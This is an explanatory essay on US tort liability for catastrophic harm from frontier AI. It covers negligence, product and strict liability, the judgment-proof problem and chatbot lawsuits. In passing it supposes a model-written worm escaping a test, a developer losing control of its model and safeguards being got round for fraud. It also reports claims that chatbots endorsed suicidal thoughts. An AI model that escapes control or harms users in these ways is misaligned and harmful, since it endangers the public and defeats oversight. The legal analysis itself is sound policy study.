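# Liability for Catastrophic Harm from Frontier AI: The Proposed Regimes

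## Tort law and the problem of catastrophic harm

When an AI model contributes to a disaster, civil liability law determines who has to pay and how much. In the United States, that law is mostly tort law. A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for money or a court order. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants to use tort law to reduce catastrophic AI risk. In an interview with Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he said that tort law covers nearly every civil suit against a private party that isn't about a broken contract, including suits over car crashes, punches, medical malpractice and dangerous products.

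Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the companies that train them are frontier developers. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the handful that dominate the field. Bills that single out these companies usually identify them by how much computing power or money goes into training. The models are awkward for lawyers because they have such a wide range of uses. An older, narrow model might steer a car or diagnose a disease, but a frontier model can write software, help with research or carry out a long plan on the internet, and its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it.

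Catastrophic harm means mass deaths, attacks on infrastructure, or losses too large for any company to pay. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) gives cyberattacks, bioweapon misuse and loss of human control as examples. Such harm could come from an accident or loss of control. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm as a test, and the worm escapes and spreads to millions of machines. Harm could also come from misuse, if a criminal builds the worm with a model that its developer released without decent safeguards. Or a system that depends on AI could fail, such as a power grid that goes down because the model helping to run it breaks.

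### How a negligence claim works

The usual claim after an accident is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose a technician in a virus laboratory asks a frontier model how long to heat a sample to make it safe, and the model gives too short a time. A colleague handles the sample, falls ill and dies, and the infection spreads into the town. To win a negligence suit against the developer, the colleague's family must prove duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and damage.

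Duty is usually the easiest element to establish. Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) conclude in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer from the research organisation RAND, that AI developers owe this duty by default, even without legislation on AI. The duty does not come from a contract, so it does not matter that the colleague never used the model.

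Negligence law protects people against purely financial or emotional loss only in narrow circumstances. Restaurants that lose a season's trade to a quarantine, for example, have suffered a purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI sales agent that malfunctions through its developer's carelessness and defrauds a customer, who has no claim against anyone under existing negligence doctrine. Much of the loss from a large cyberattack could be unrecoverable for the same reason, since an attack can drain accounts and stop trade without injuring anybody or damaging property.

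A developer breaches its duty when it fails to take the care a reasonable developer would have taken. A jury decides whether it did, and gives heavy weight to industry practice. If rival companies test their models on laboratory safety before release and this developer did not, that is strong evidence of negligence, as is breaking a safety statute. But a developer that obeyed every rule can still be found negligent, because courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out.

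The family must then show that the breach caused the death. Factual cause means that the death would not have happened without the breach. In practice, the family has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken and show that it would have prevented the death. Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that not building the system does not count as such a precaution. If the technician would have copied the same wrong heating time from an old handbook anyway, the claim fails on causation, however careless the developer was.

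Proximate cause is the legal limit on which consequences of an act a defendant must pay for, and it depends mostly on foreseeability. A colleague's illness is a foreseeable result of bad advice about a live virus. It is much harder to predict whether the illness of the ten-thousandth patient, on another continent, would also count as foreseeable. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, judges sometimes cut off liability because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair or undesirable. A defendant would press that argument hardest after a catastrophe.

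Someone else's act can also break the chain of causation. If a thief had taken the sample and released it on purpose, the developer would argue that the thief caused the deaths. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey find that most American courts would still hold a careless defendant liable if it could reasonably have foreseen the other person's act. In practice, some courts require the act to be especially foreseeable, and some decline to impose liability even then.

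Damage, the last element, is an actual loss such as a death, an illness or a wrecked building. If the technician had checked the heating time and caught the mistake, the developer would owe nothing, even though it had taken the same risk.

### Strict liability, product liability and damages

Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careful. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives the example of a neighbour's dog that slips through the fence and damages a car. The neighbour pays, however good the fence was. Courts apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are reluctant to add to it. If training or releasing a frontier model were on the list, the family in the laboratory case would not need to prove breach.

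Product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute defective products. It mixes strict liability with negligence, in proportions that vary by state, though people often call it strict. The RAND primer covers two tests for a defective design. A risk-utility test weighs the product's dangers against its benefits and the cost of a safer design, which is close to asking whether the designer was careful. Under a consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. A seller can also be liable for a missing or inadequate warning. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, liability for defective design has moved closer to negligence since 1998.

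Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, thinks product liability is among the most promising approaches to AI harm because courts would focus on defects in the AI product itself. That would help the laboratory family, who could point to the model's bad answer without first examining its developer's internal decisions. Ramakrishnan objects that product liability does not cover many cases without a commercial sale or distribution, including models used only within a company, stolen models, and many open-source releases. A loss-of-control accident inside a developer's own data centre would be one such case.

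A claimant who wins normally gets compensatory damages, which is money to make up for the loss. In theory, the award leaves the claimant as well off as if the injury had never happened. Lost wages are easy enough to calculate, but for pain and suffering, juries hear experts and choose an amount. Punitive damages are money beyond the claimant's loss, meant to punish or deter. Weil told Filan that current law requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that the Constitution limits how large they can be in proportion to compensatory damages. Ordinary carelessness in testing a model would not be enough, but releasing it after engineers had warned that it regularly got the heating times wrong might be.

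### Who can sue, and where

The injured person can sue, or the family or estate can if that person has died. Several companies may have contributed to the harm. If one trained a model, a second adapted it to laboratory work and a third sold it to laboratories, the claimant can sue all three. In most states, Weil told Filan, the claimant can collect the whole award from any one company found liable, which can then pursue the others for their shares. In other states each company pays only its own share. The difference matters a good deal when the company that sold the model is a start-up with no money and the one that trained it is a frontier developer.

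US tort law is mostly state law, so it varies by state, and judges made most of it case by case. Claimants file in state courts or, in many cases, in federal courts, which generally apply state tort law. Judges decide questions of law, such as whether the defendant owed a duty or whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, while juries decide questions of fact, such as whether the defendant was careless and how much the claimant lost. A disaster that crossed state lines could leave a developer defending lawsuits in dozens of courts under different rules.

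### A developer's position today

Congress is unlikely to replace this patchwork soon. In early 2025, Romanosky and colleagues polled 24 US experts on AI technology and policy, who rated the chance of comprehensive federal measures against AI catastrophe within five to ten years as low. States have been more active, and Ramakrishnan lists several new statutes, including a California law that stops defendants from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. These statutes add to general tort law but leave most of it in place.

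Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey concluded in 2024 that this general law already exposes developers to considerable liability, especially those that skip the leading companies' safety practices. These practices include testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring how customers use a model, protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft, and releasing it in ways that make its safeguards hard to remove. A developer that does these things lowers both the risk of harm and the risk of losing in court. They were far less sure about liability for misuse, where they thought states might well split as they have over guns. In a 2026 paper written alone, Ramakrishnan still finds that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

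There was almost no case law on general-purpose models when the primer came out. The most important ruling since then came in a suit by Megan Garcia against Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Her 14-year-old son had become absorbed in the app and taken his own life. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her case go forward (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, 2025). The company had argued that its app was a service and therefore not subject to product liability. The court treated the app as a product insofar as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than from the ideas or expressions in it.

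In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the court held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk of harm that the defendants could control, which was enough for a duty of care in negligence. The defendants also invoked the First Amendment, but the court was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The free-speech group FIRE calls the judge's analysis of that issue cursory.

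It is doubtful how far the ruling would help the victims of a catastrophe. Its distinction between design and ideas is hard to apply to the laboratory case, where the dangerous thing the model produced was information. Courts generally refuse to treat information as a product, so the family would have to base their claim on the missing safeguard rather than the wrong answer. The ruling is also a weak precedent. A federal trial court interpreting Florida law issued it on a motion to dismiss, when the judge had to take Garcia's allegations as true, and the parties settled in January 2026. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, an article by defence lawyers on Mondaq, describes the product question as still open after the ruling. That understates the ruling, which did classify the app as a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims, but no appeal court has endorsed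 the classification and no jury ever applied it.

The next ruling on AI developers' liability may come from California. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), grouped a set of suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. The National Law Review counts twelve suits, in which plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. In April a federal judge declined to pause a related suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). State and federal courts may therefore rule differently on similar facts.

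Social media cases suggest that claimants may not need to have software classed as a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The court had refused to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

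The private suit closest to catastrophic misuse concerns the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*), and the dispute was still pending at that point. A ruling would be early evidence of how courts treat the foreseeability of misuse, a question the RAND primer left open.

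The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers whose summaries of the law carry weight in court, is preparing further guidance. In October 2024 it approved a project, *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, to draw principles for AI harm from existing tort doctrine.

### Four difficulties

Better guidance would still leave four difficulties, and each proposed liability regime is meant to solve at least one of them. Proving fault is the most familiar. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* describes a developer that does all the standard testing before release, after which somebody gets round the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. The developer is unlikely to be liable under negligence law, probably even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak. Industry custom helps a claimant against a developer that lags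 behind its rivals, but is much less useful when the whole industry is taking the same risk.

Causation is harder to prove with AI than with a car or a drug. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a criminal who steals someone's bank login with a model's help. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which company's model it was. After an engineered epidemic, investigators might have to work out which of several models the attacker had consulted and whether its answers made any difference.

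The threat of damages also stops deterring a developer once the harm exceeds what it can pay. The developer can lose no more than its assets and insurance, so a larger disaster costs it nothing extra.

Some harms also cannot be repaired by any damages award. In his conversation with Filan, Weil gives human extinction as the extreme case, since it would leave nobody to bring a claim. He also includes any disaster severe enough to stop the legal system from functioning, because survivors might then have valid claims but no court to hear them.

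## Whether damages can deter a harm too large to pay for

Economists usually judge a liability rule by how much care it leads people to take. Care costs money, so more of it isn't always better. Suppose a developer spends x on care before releasing a model. Let p(x) be the chance of a catastrophe at that level of spending, and L the loss if one happens. Spending more lowers the chance, though each further dollar lowers it by less. The cost to society is the spending plus the expected loss, meaning the loss multiplied by its chance:

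x + p(x)L

The best level of care minimizes this total, so the developer should keep spending on care until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

A developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes, and can afford to, faces the same total as society and chooses the same level of care. But suppose its assets, A, are smaller than L. It cannot lose more than A, so it minimises

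x + p(x)A

and stops spending too early. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000, who will treat an accident costing $100,000 exactly like one costing $30,000. Such a person is judgment-proof, which means owing more than one's assets and insurance can pay. Large companies can be judgment-proof too. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, mentions oil spills, explosions and drugs with bad side effects as harms that could use up everything a big company owns.

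### A $10 trillion example

Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and its new model has a 2 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. Better testing and security would cost $200 million and cut the chance to 1 in 10,000. Society's expected loss would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the precaution is worth five times its cost. But the developer can't pay more than its $100 billion in assets, so the damages it expects to pay would fall only from $20 million to $10 million. It declines to spend $200 million to save $10 million. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $2 trillion in assets.

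Because the developer's assets are 1% of the possible loss, it bears only one cent of each dollar of expected harm. It therefore stops spending on precautions when another dollar would still prevent $100 of expected harm.

The same problem distorts the decision to release the model at all. Without the precaution, the release exposes other people to $2 billion of expected harm but costs the developer only $20 million in expected liability. A developer that expects $50 million in profit will therefore release the model. Shavell describes an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the utility itself has only $100 million to lose.

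Even these figures hold only if the victims sue. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) multiplies the expected payment by the chance of a lawsuit. If that chance is one half, the precaution saves the developer $5 million instead of $10 million. A lawsuit may also fail. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) reports that Tesla and Uber escaped liability in most cases over crashes involving self-driving technology, and that no US jury found Tesla liable for a crash involving its Autopilot until August 2025.

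Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, so a developer's expected liability for causing it is zero, however rich the developer is. A precaution that only lowers the risk of extinction therefore saves the developer nothing in damages. Its managers would still have a reason to pay for the precaution, because they would die too. But that reason reflects only the value they place on their own lives, and liability law would not make them account for the other eight billion people.

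### Whether negligence works better than strict liability

Shavell found that judgment-proof companies tend to take more care under negligence than under strict liability. Extra care only makes a payout less likely under strict liability, whereas under negligence a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the catastrophe happens. If a court counted the $200 million precaution as part of reasonable care, buying it would save the developer the whole $20 million of expected liability. That is twice the saving under strict liability, but only a tenth of what the precaution costs.

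Ramakrishnan, who prefers negligence to strict liability for frontier AI, illustrates this point with an example. A developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programmes to guard against a $200 billion harm. The last two columns of the table below show each programme's cost plus the expected loss, first for society and then for the developer under strict liability.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of harm | Total for society | Total for the developer |
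|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but under strict liability the developer picks the basic one. Ramakrishnan's numbers only partly support his view that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to do better, one that depends on how closely courts' idea of reasonable care follows the reduction in risk. If courts would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer can pay $50 million and owe no damages, which is cheaper than the $60 million alternative. But if they would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer does best to keep the basic one and risk bankruptcy, so the stricter standard leads to less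 care.

He also argues that under negligence, a company's top lawyer can tell its leaders that following best practice gives them some protection against ruin. Strict liability removes that argument, so engineers and salespeople may end up making more of the decisions.

*On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite ranking when care costs money. Shavell treated care as effort to keep the mathematics simple. But money spent on precautions is money that victims can no longer collect, so care is slightly discounted for a developer that a catastrophe would bankrupt anyway. In the $10 trillion example, this discount is worth only about $20,000, so negligence still gives the stronger incentive.

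### Liability or regulation

Shavell considered several ways to restore the missing incentive. A government could admit only companies with enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause, although Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may keep out companies that ought to operate. A minimum high enough to cover a $10 trillion harm would keep out every company. Courts could make a parent company pay for harm its subsidiary causes, but only up to the value of the parent's own assets. The threat of prison can deter managers who have little money at stake, but criminal punishment is costly for society. The government could also require companies to carry liability insurance, or require the precaution directly.

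Regulation can also fall short because regulators know less than companies do. In his 1983 model, Shavell assumes that each company knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only the range across the industry and has to set a single standard. The best single standard suits a company of average risk, so the most dangerous companies take too little care and the safest take too much. Liability adjusts to each company's risk, but it deters less when companies lack the assets to pay damages or are unlikely to be sued.

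The best policy in the model usually combines a safety standard with liability. The regulator can set a somewhat looser standard than it would need without lawsuits, because the riskier companies will exceed it to avoid liability. But if companies have few enough assets, or are unlikely enough to be sued, none of them does more than the standard requires, and liability adds no further deterrence.

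Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether they would be sued, and administrative costs. Frontier developers know much more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability, but they could not pay for a catastrophe, which favours regulation. Most harms from AI will be far smaller than $100 billion, however, and a frontier developer could pay for those in full. The case for regulation is therefore much stronger for the worst outcomes than for everyday accidents.

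Van der Merwe and colleagues came to a similar view of frontier AI in 2024. They give tort law an "important, albeit subsidiary" role and would choose regulation if they had to pick one. They cite the limit on what companies can pay and add that tort law barely covers harms such as election interference, which need not injure anybody or damage property. They still want lawsuits alongside regulation because courts can judge a new technology case by case, without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and because a company would find it harder to influence judges in many states than one central regulator.

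Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants liability to be the main tool for governing AI, with regulation filling the gaps. He thinks the main problem is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, and that liability addresses this directly. He agrees that current law cannot deter very large harms. His solution is to make developers pay earlier, through punitive damages after a near-miss, an incident that did limited harm but came from conduct that risked a catastrophe.

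Weil argues that regulators are good at making companies adopt established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. A developer that expects to pay for any harm it causes has a reason to invent better methods. He thinks only strict liability gives this incentive, because negligence requires no more than known precautions. He adds that developers would probably adopt many of the most worthwhile rules voluntarily if they expected to be liable.

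A tax on risk would also make developers pay, and it would not depend on anyone surviving to sue. Weil doubts it would work for AI. A ton of carbon dioxide adds a reasonably well-understood amount to climate risk, but it is much harder to estimate how much one company's decision adds to the risk of an AI catastrophe. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, notes that under liability the state doesn't have to estimate risk, because injurers pay for harm that has happened. Under Weil's proposal for near-miss damages, however, a jury would have to estimate the chance and size of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of this kind, and that a jury would at least have seen how a particular system failed.

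The scheme also depends on near-misses happening. Weil concedes that developers may take excessive risks if they and their insurers are confident that no smaller failure will precede a catastrophe. The scheme could also fail if the cheapest way to prevent small accidents did little to prevent large ones. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but he does not estimate how common near-misses would be, even though the deterrent depends heavily on their frequency.

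Weil and Ramakrishnan later disagreed about whether releasing a model can itself be negligent. In a July 2026 manuscript, Weil argued that a court cannot find negligence if no known precaution could have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model despite the danger can be negligent. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 Pennsylvania case in which the court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In each case he found involving an AI developer, the developer said it had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

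His reading of the law is persuasive for a model whose dangers were obvious before release, but it is less clear how a jury would treat a model that passed every available test.

### Rivals, optimism and delay

Competition also raises the cost of care for a frontier developer. If careful testing delays a release by a month, x includes any business lost to a faster rival during that month as well as the testing bill. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that carelessness at one company can weaken the others' incentives to be responsible. Liability can make a careless rival pay only if it applies to that rival, which is doubtful for a company in another country.

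Liability also doesn't cover some of the ways racing causes harm. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that causes harm. No court would plausibly make Meta pay for that harm. Weil would address racing through international coordination and perhaps antitrust exemptions, which might let companies agree to slow down.

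Developers may also be wrong about their own models. In an extension of his 1983 model, Shavell found that companies that underestimate their risks take even less care, while companies that overestimate them take more, which offsets some of the effect of limited assets. If the developer in the $10 trillion example thinks its model is ten times safer than it is, it expects the precaution to save it only $1 million. Competition may make this worse, because the company most confident in its model has the least reason to wait. Weil would require liability insurance, so that the insurer, a more cautious company, also has to assess the risk.

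The wait for a judgment can also weaken deterrence. Van der Merwe and colleagues put it at several years or even decades in many cases. To a company that discounts future costs by 10% a year, $10 million due in ten years is worth less than $4 million today. Most claims also settle, so courts issue few rulings from which developers can learn what the law requires. Weil answers that legislatures can set the rules in advance, since developers respond to the liability they expect. That would clarify the rules, but developers would still discount a payment ten years away. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that the prospect of a long lawsuit can itself make companies more careful.

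A long wait is particularly dangerous if the developer has already caused more harm than it can pay for. Ramakrishnan points out that it may then take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. A second disaster would add little to its losses, because it already expects to lose everything. A frontier developer might gamble by racing even faster towards superhuman AI. The promise of a government rescue wouldn't entirely remove this temptation, since the managers could still lose their money and status if the company failed.

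### The disincentive to investigate

Ramakrishnan also objects that safety research creates evidence against the developer, which is a problem even for harms the developer can afford. If a developer tests whether its model can help make a biological weapon and finds that it can, a future claimant can use the result to show that the model caused the harm and that the developer knew about the danger. That knowledge may also expose the developer to punitive damages. A company thinking only of its finances may prefer not to run the test, or not to publish the result.

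Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same temptation, but Ramakrishnan thinks it is worse in AI. US regulators can require chemical companies to test their products and report the results, and he sees no comparable regime for AI. This slightly overstates the difference, since he himself reports that California and New York now require frontier developers to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. He is more concerned that society depends on developers to discover the risks, because they have most of the expertise and the most advanced models.

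The temptation can also affect how a developer releases a model. If customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can keep logs that may later help victims prove what happened. Publishing the weights can be riskier and yet make the developer harder to sue, because victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the criminal used.

One reply to this argument is that testing can help a developer in court. After the teenager Adam Raine died by suicide, his family sued OpenAI, alleging that it had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI cited thorough testing before release as evidence of reasonable care. Without tests, its defence would have been weaker. But the complaint also relied on reports that safety staff had objected to the schedule, so a written record can help either side.

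Ramakrishnan considers strict liability a partial solution to the problem at best. Claimants would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence of bad conduct would still expose the developer to punitive damages and probably to larger awards for pain and suffering. Evidence that the model caused the harm would become more damaging, because the developer could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful.

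Legislatures could also penalize developers for remaining ignorant of the dangers of their systems. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for harmful incidents and disclose them, or that don't hire independent experts to investigate their risks. After a catastrophe, directors who had not hired such experts could be personally liable, which would put their own money at stake even if the company was already certain to go bankrupt. Haykel describes the opposite approach, which gives developers immunity from liability in return for outside audits and disclosure. Immunity would remove developers' reason for secrecy, but it would also give them less reason to be careful.

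Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks under independent supervision. In September 2024, he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. He now says that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging. His current position is stronger for harms that could bankrupt a developer, because a duty to investigate applies however few assets the company has.

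### Evidence from other industries

Companies may not behave as these models predict, so it matters whether lawsuits have made other industries safer. Ramakrishnan cites Conor Dwyer Reynolds's 2016 study of car recalls, which found evidence that investigations by private litigants help start recalls. Claimants often hire engineers to examine a design for defects, and the engineers' findings can lead to action on every car of that model. This partly answers the worry about secrecy, since a lawsuit can expose what a company would rather not reveal. The study is weaker evidence that lawsuits deter harm, because the investigation usually begins after somebody has been hurt, which would be too late in a catastrophe.

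Bad publicity may also deter companies more than damages do. Ramakrishnan quotes the legal scholar Brian Fitzpatrick, who draws that conclusion from several empirical studies, including a 1993 article on companies that committed criminal fraud. If he is right, a lawsuit over a modest AI accident may deter developers more than the size of the award suggests. The finding is harder to apply to a catastrophe, because bad publicity costs a company future business, and a developer worth $100 billion, counting all the profits it expects to make, can lose no more than that.

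## Strict liability for developing frontier AI

A developer can take every known precaution and still release a model that causes a disaster. Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether the victims would then have a negligence claim. The victims would not need to prove negligence if the law treated frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, because such activities are subject to strict liability.

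### From Rylands to the Restatements

The doctrine goes back to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 House of Lords decision. John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, had hired contractors to build a reservoir. The water broke through old mine shafts beneath it and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but he had to pay. The judges held that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do damage if it escapes keeps it there at his own risk, at least if the use of the land is "non-natural".

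American courts took up the rule unevenly, and the American Law Institute has restated it three times. Its first Restatement of Torts, in the 1930s, covered "ultrahazardous" activities. These carried a risk of serious harm that even the utmost care could not remove, and they were not in common usage. Explosives qualified because relatively few people handled them, even though builders could not do without them. The Second Restatement changed the name to "abnormally dangerous" in 1977 and gave courts six factors to weigh. Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, reprints the list from section 520, which runs roughly as follows:

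- (a) whether there is a high risk of some harm to people, land or goods
- (b) how likely it is that the harm would be great
- (c) whether reasonable care would fail to eliminate the risk
- (d) how far the activity is from being a matter of common usage
- (e) whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens
- (f) how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

In *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.*, a Washington case about a natural gas leak, Pearson wrote that the first two factors are not enough by themselves.

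The Third Restatement replaced the list with a two-part test in section 20, which appears in *Strict Liability*, a Lewis & Clark Law School class handout. The activity must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Location and social value are no longer separate factors.

### Why a court refused in Indiana Harbor

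Posner (1990), in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad Company v. American Cyanamid Company*, gave the best-known explanation of when a court should apply negligence rather than strict liability. The chemical manufacturer Cyanamid had loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, which is flammable and highly toxic, into a leased railway tank car in Louisiana. In January 1979 the car started leaking in the Indiana Harbor Belt's yard near Chicago, and about 3,000 people had to leave their homes. The state ordered the railroad to clean up the site, which cost just under $1 million, and the railroad sued Cyanamid to recover the cost. The trial judge held Cyanamid strictly liable, largely because the yard was next to a residential area.

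The appeal court reversed that ruling. Posner started with factor (c), reasoning that strict liability is unnecessary if careful people could have avoided the accident. He contrasted the leak with an 1822 case about a balloonist who landed in a New York vegetable garden. Nobody then knew how to make ballooning safe, so more care would not have helped. Strict liability gave the balloonist a reason to fly somewhere less populated, or to fly less.

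The acrylonitrile spilled because somebody had been careless, not because it had eaten through the tank. Posner thought the danger of a spill was negligible if a tank car was well maintained. He also doubted that strict liability would lead to safer routes, since railway hubs are in cities and a detour might mean a longer journey on worse track.

Sykes thinks the result was sensible but criticizes the Restatement's factors. He would have preferred to dismiss the strict liability claim because the railroad was in the business of moving the chemical and had accepted the risk. That reasoning would not help an AI developer much, since the victims of an epidemic would not have accepted the risk. Posner's reasoning would help a developer a good deal if the disaster began with a skipped test or a badly protected server.

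### How well frontier AI fits the tests

Factor (b) fits best, because the harm could be enormous. Factor (a) is more doubtful, since nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe from past experience. The commentary to section 520 helps claimants because it allows a comparatively slight chance to suffice if the harm would be great enough, as in its example of a nuclear explosion. The Third Restatement's "highly significant risk" may be harder to show. In one of the Lewis & Clark examples, a farmer burns straw on his fields, and about 10% of such fires escape despite all reasonable precautions. A developer would argue that a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe is far lower, and a claimant would respond that an AI catastrophe could kill a million people, which the farmer's fire could not.

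The hardest question is whether reasonable care removes the risk. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues that a model's guardrails will be imperfect however carefully its developer builds them. If that is right, a frontier model is more like the balloon than the tank car. But some AI disasters would have ordinary causes that negligence law can deal with, such as a developer leaving its weights where a thief could easily copy them. A court has to classify the activity as a whole, so each side would argue from the kind of accident that supports its case.

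Deliberate misuse fits the Third Restatement's test for abnormally dangerous activities especially poorly. The test concerns the risk that would remain if all actors took reasonable care, and a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen is not taking reasonable care. Similarly, under the official commentary, selling guns is not an abnormally dangerous activity, because the danger comes from their improper use. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) therefore overstates its case when it gives help with a bioweapon as an example of the kind of risk the law has always treated as abnormally dangerous. An accident in which a developer loses control of its own model would fit the doctrine much better.

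Whether an activity is in common usage depends on how the activity is defined. The trial judge in Indiana Harbor counted how many people took part, not how often, and concluded that very few people ship acrylonitrile by the tank car. By that measure, training a frontier model is extremely uncommon. A developer could respond by citing the Third Restatement's commentary, which treats supplying electricity or gas as common usage even if a single company does it, because the wires and pipes reach most homes. Chatbots now reach many homes too. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities will probably spread to many developers, which would weaken the argument that creating them is uncommon. Common usage would be one factor among six under the Second Restatement, but it would defeat a strict liability claim under the Third.

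The place factor makes little sense for software that can do damage anywhere with an internet connection. The nearest equivalent to flying the balloon over empty country is keeping a risky model on isolated computers instead of releasing it.

The social value of frontier AI development weighs against strict liability, especially in a state whose economy depends on developers. The trial judge in Indiana Harbor thought a court could refuse strict liability for an activity that was vital to the local economy. The Third Restatement removed this factor, so in a state that follows it, a claimant's main difficulties would be showing that frontier AI development is not a matter of common usage and that it remains highly risky even with reasonable care.

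Under section 20, even a claimant who passed the test could recover only for physical harm. If a model shut down a power grid, the families of hospital patients who died could sue, but a factory that only lost a week's production probably could not. Sykes notes that strict liability also generally covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous, so a ruling based on the risk of engineered epidemics would not help victims of AI-assisted fraud.

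### Whether judges will extend the doctrine

No court appears to have decided whether training or releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, though Florida has pleaded strict liability in a suit against an AI developer. Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts could apply the doctrine to systems with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties, if persuaded of the danger. In Noema, he compares developing such systems to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The tiger is the better comparison, because its owner chose to keep a powerful animal whose behaviour he cannot fully predict.

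Precedent is mostly against treating frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. Ramakrishnan finds that courts generally apply this doctrine to people who use dangerous things and refuse to apply it to those who sell or distribute them. A developer that sells access to a model looks more like a gun maker than a blasting contractor. A 1989 federal decision, cited in Illinois Courts' notes on jury instructions, also held that manufacturing PCBs, a class of toxic industrial chemicals, is not abnormally dangerous.

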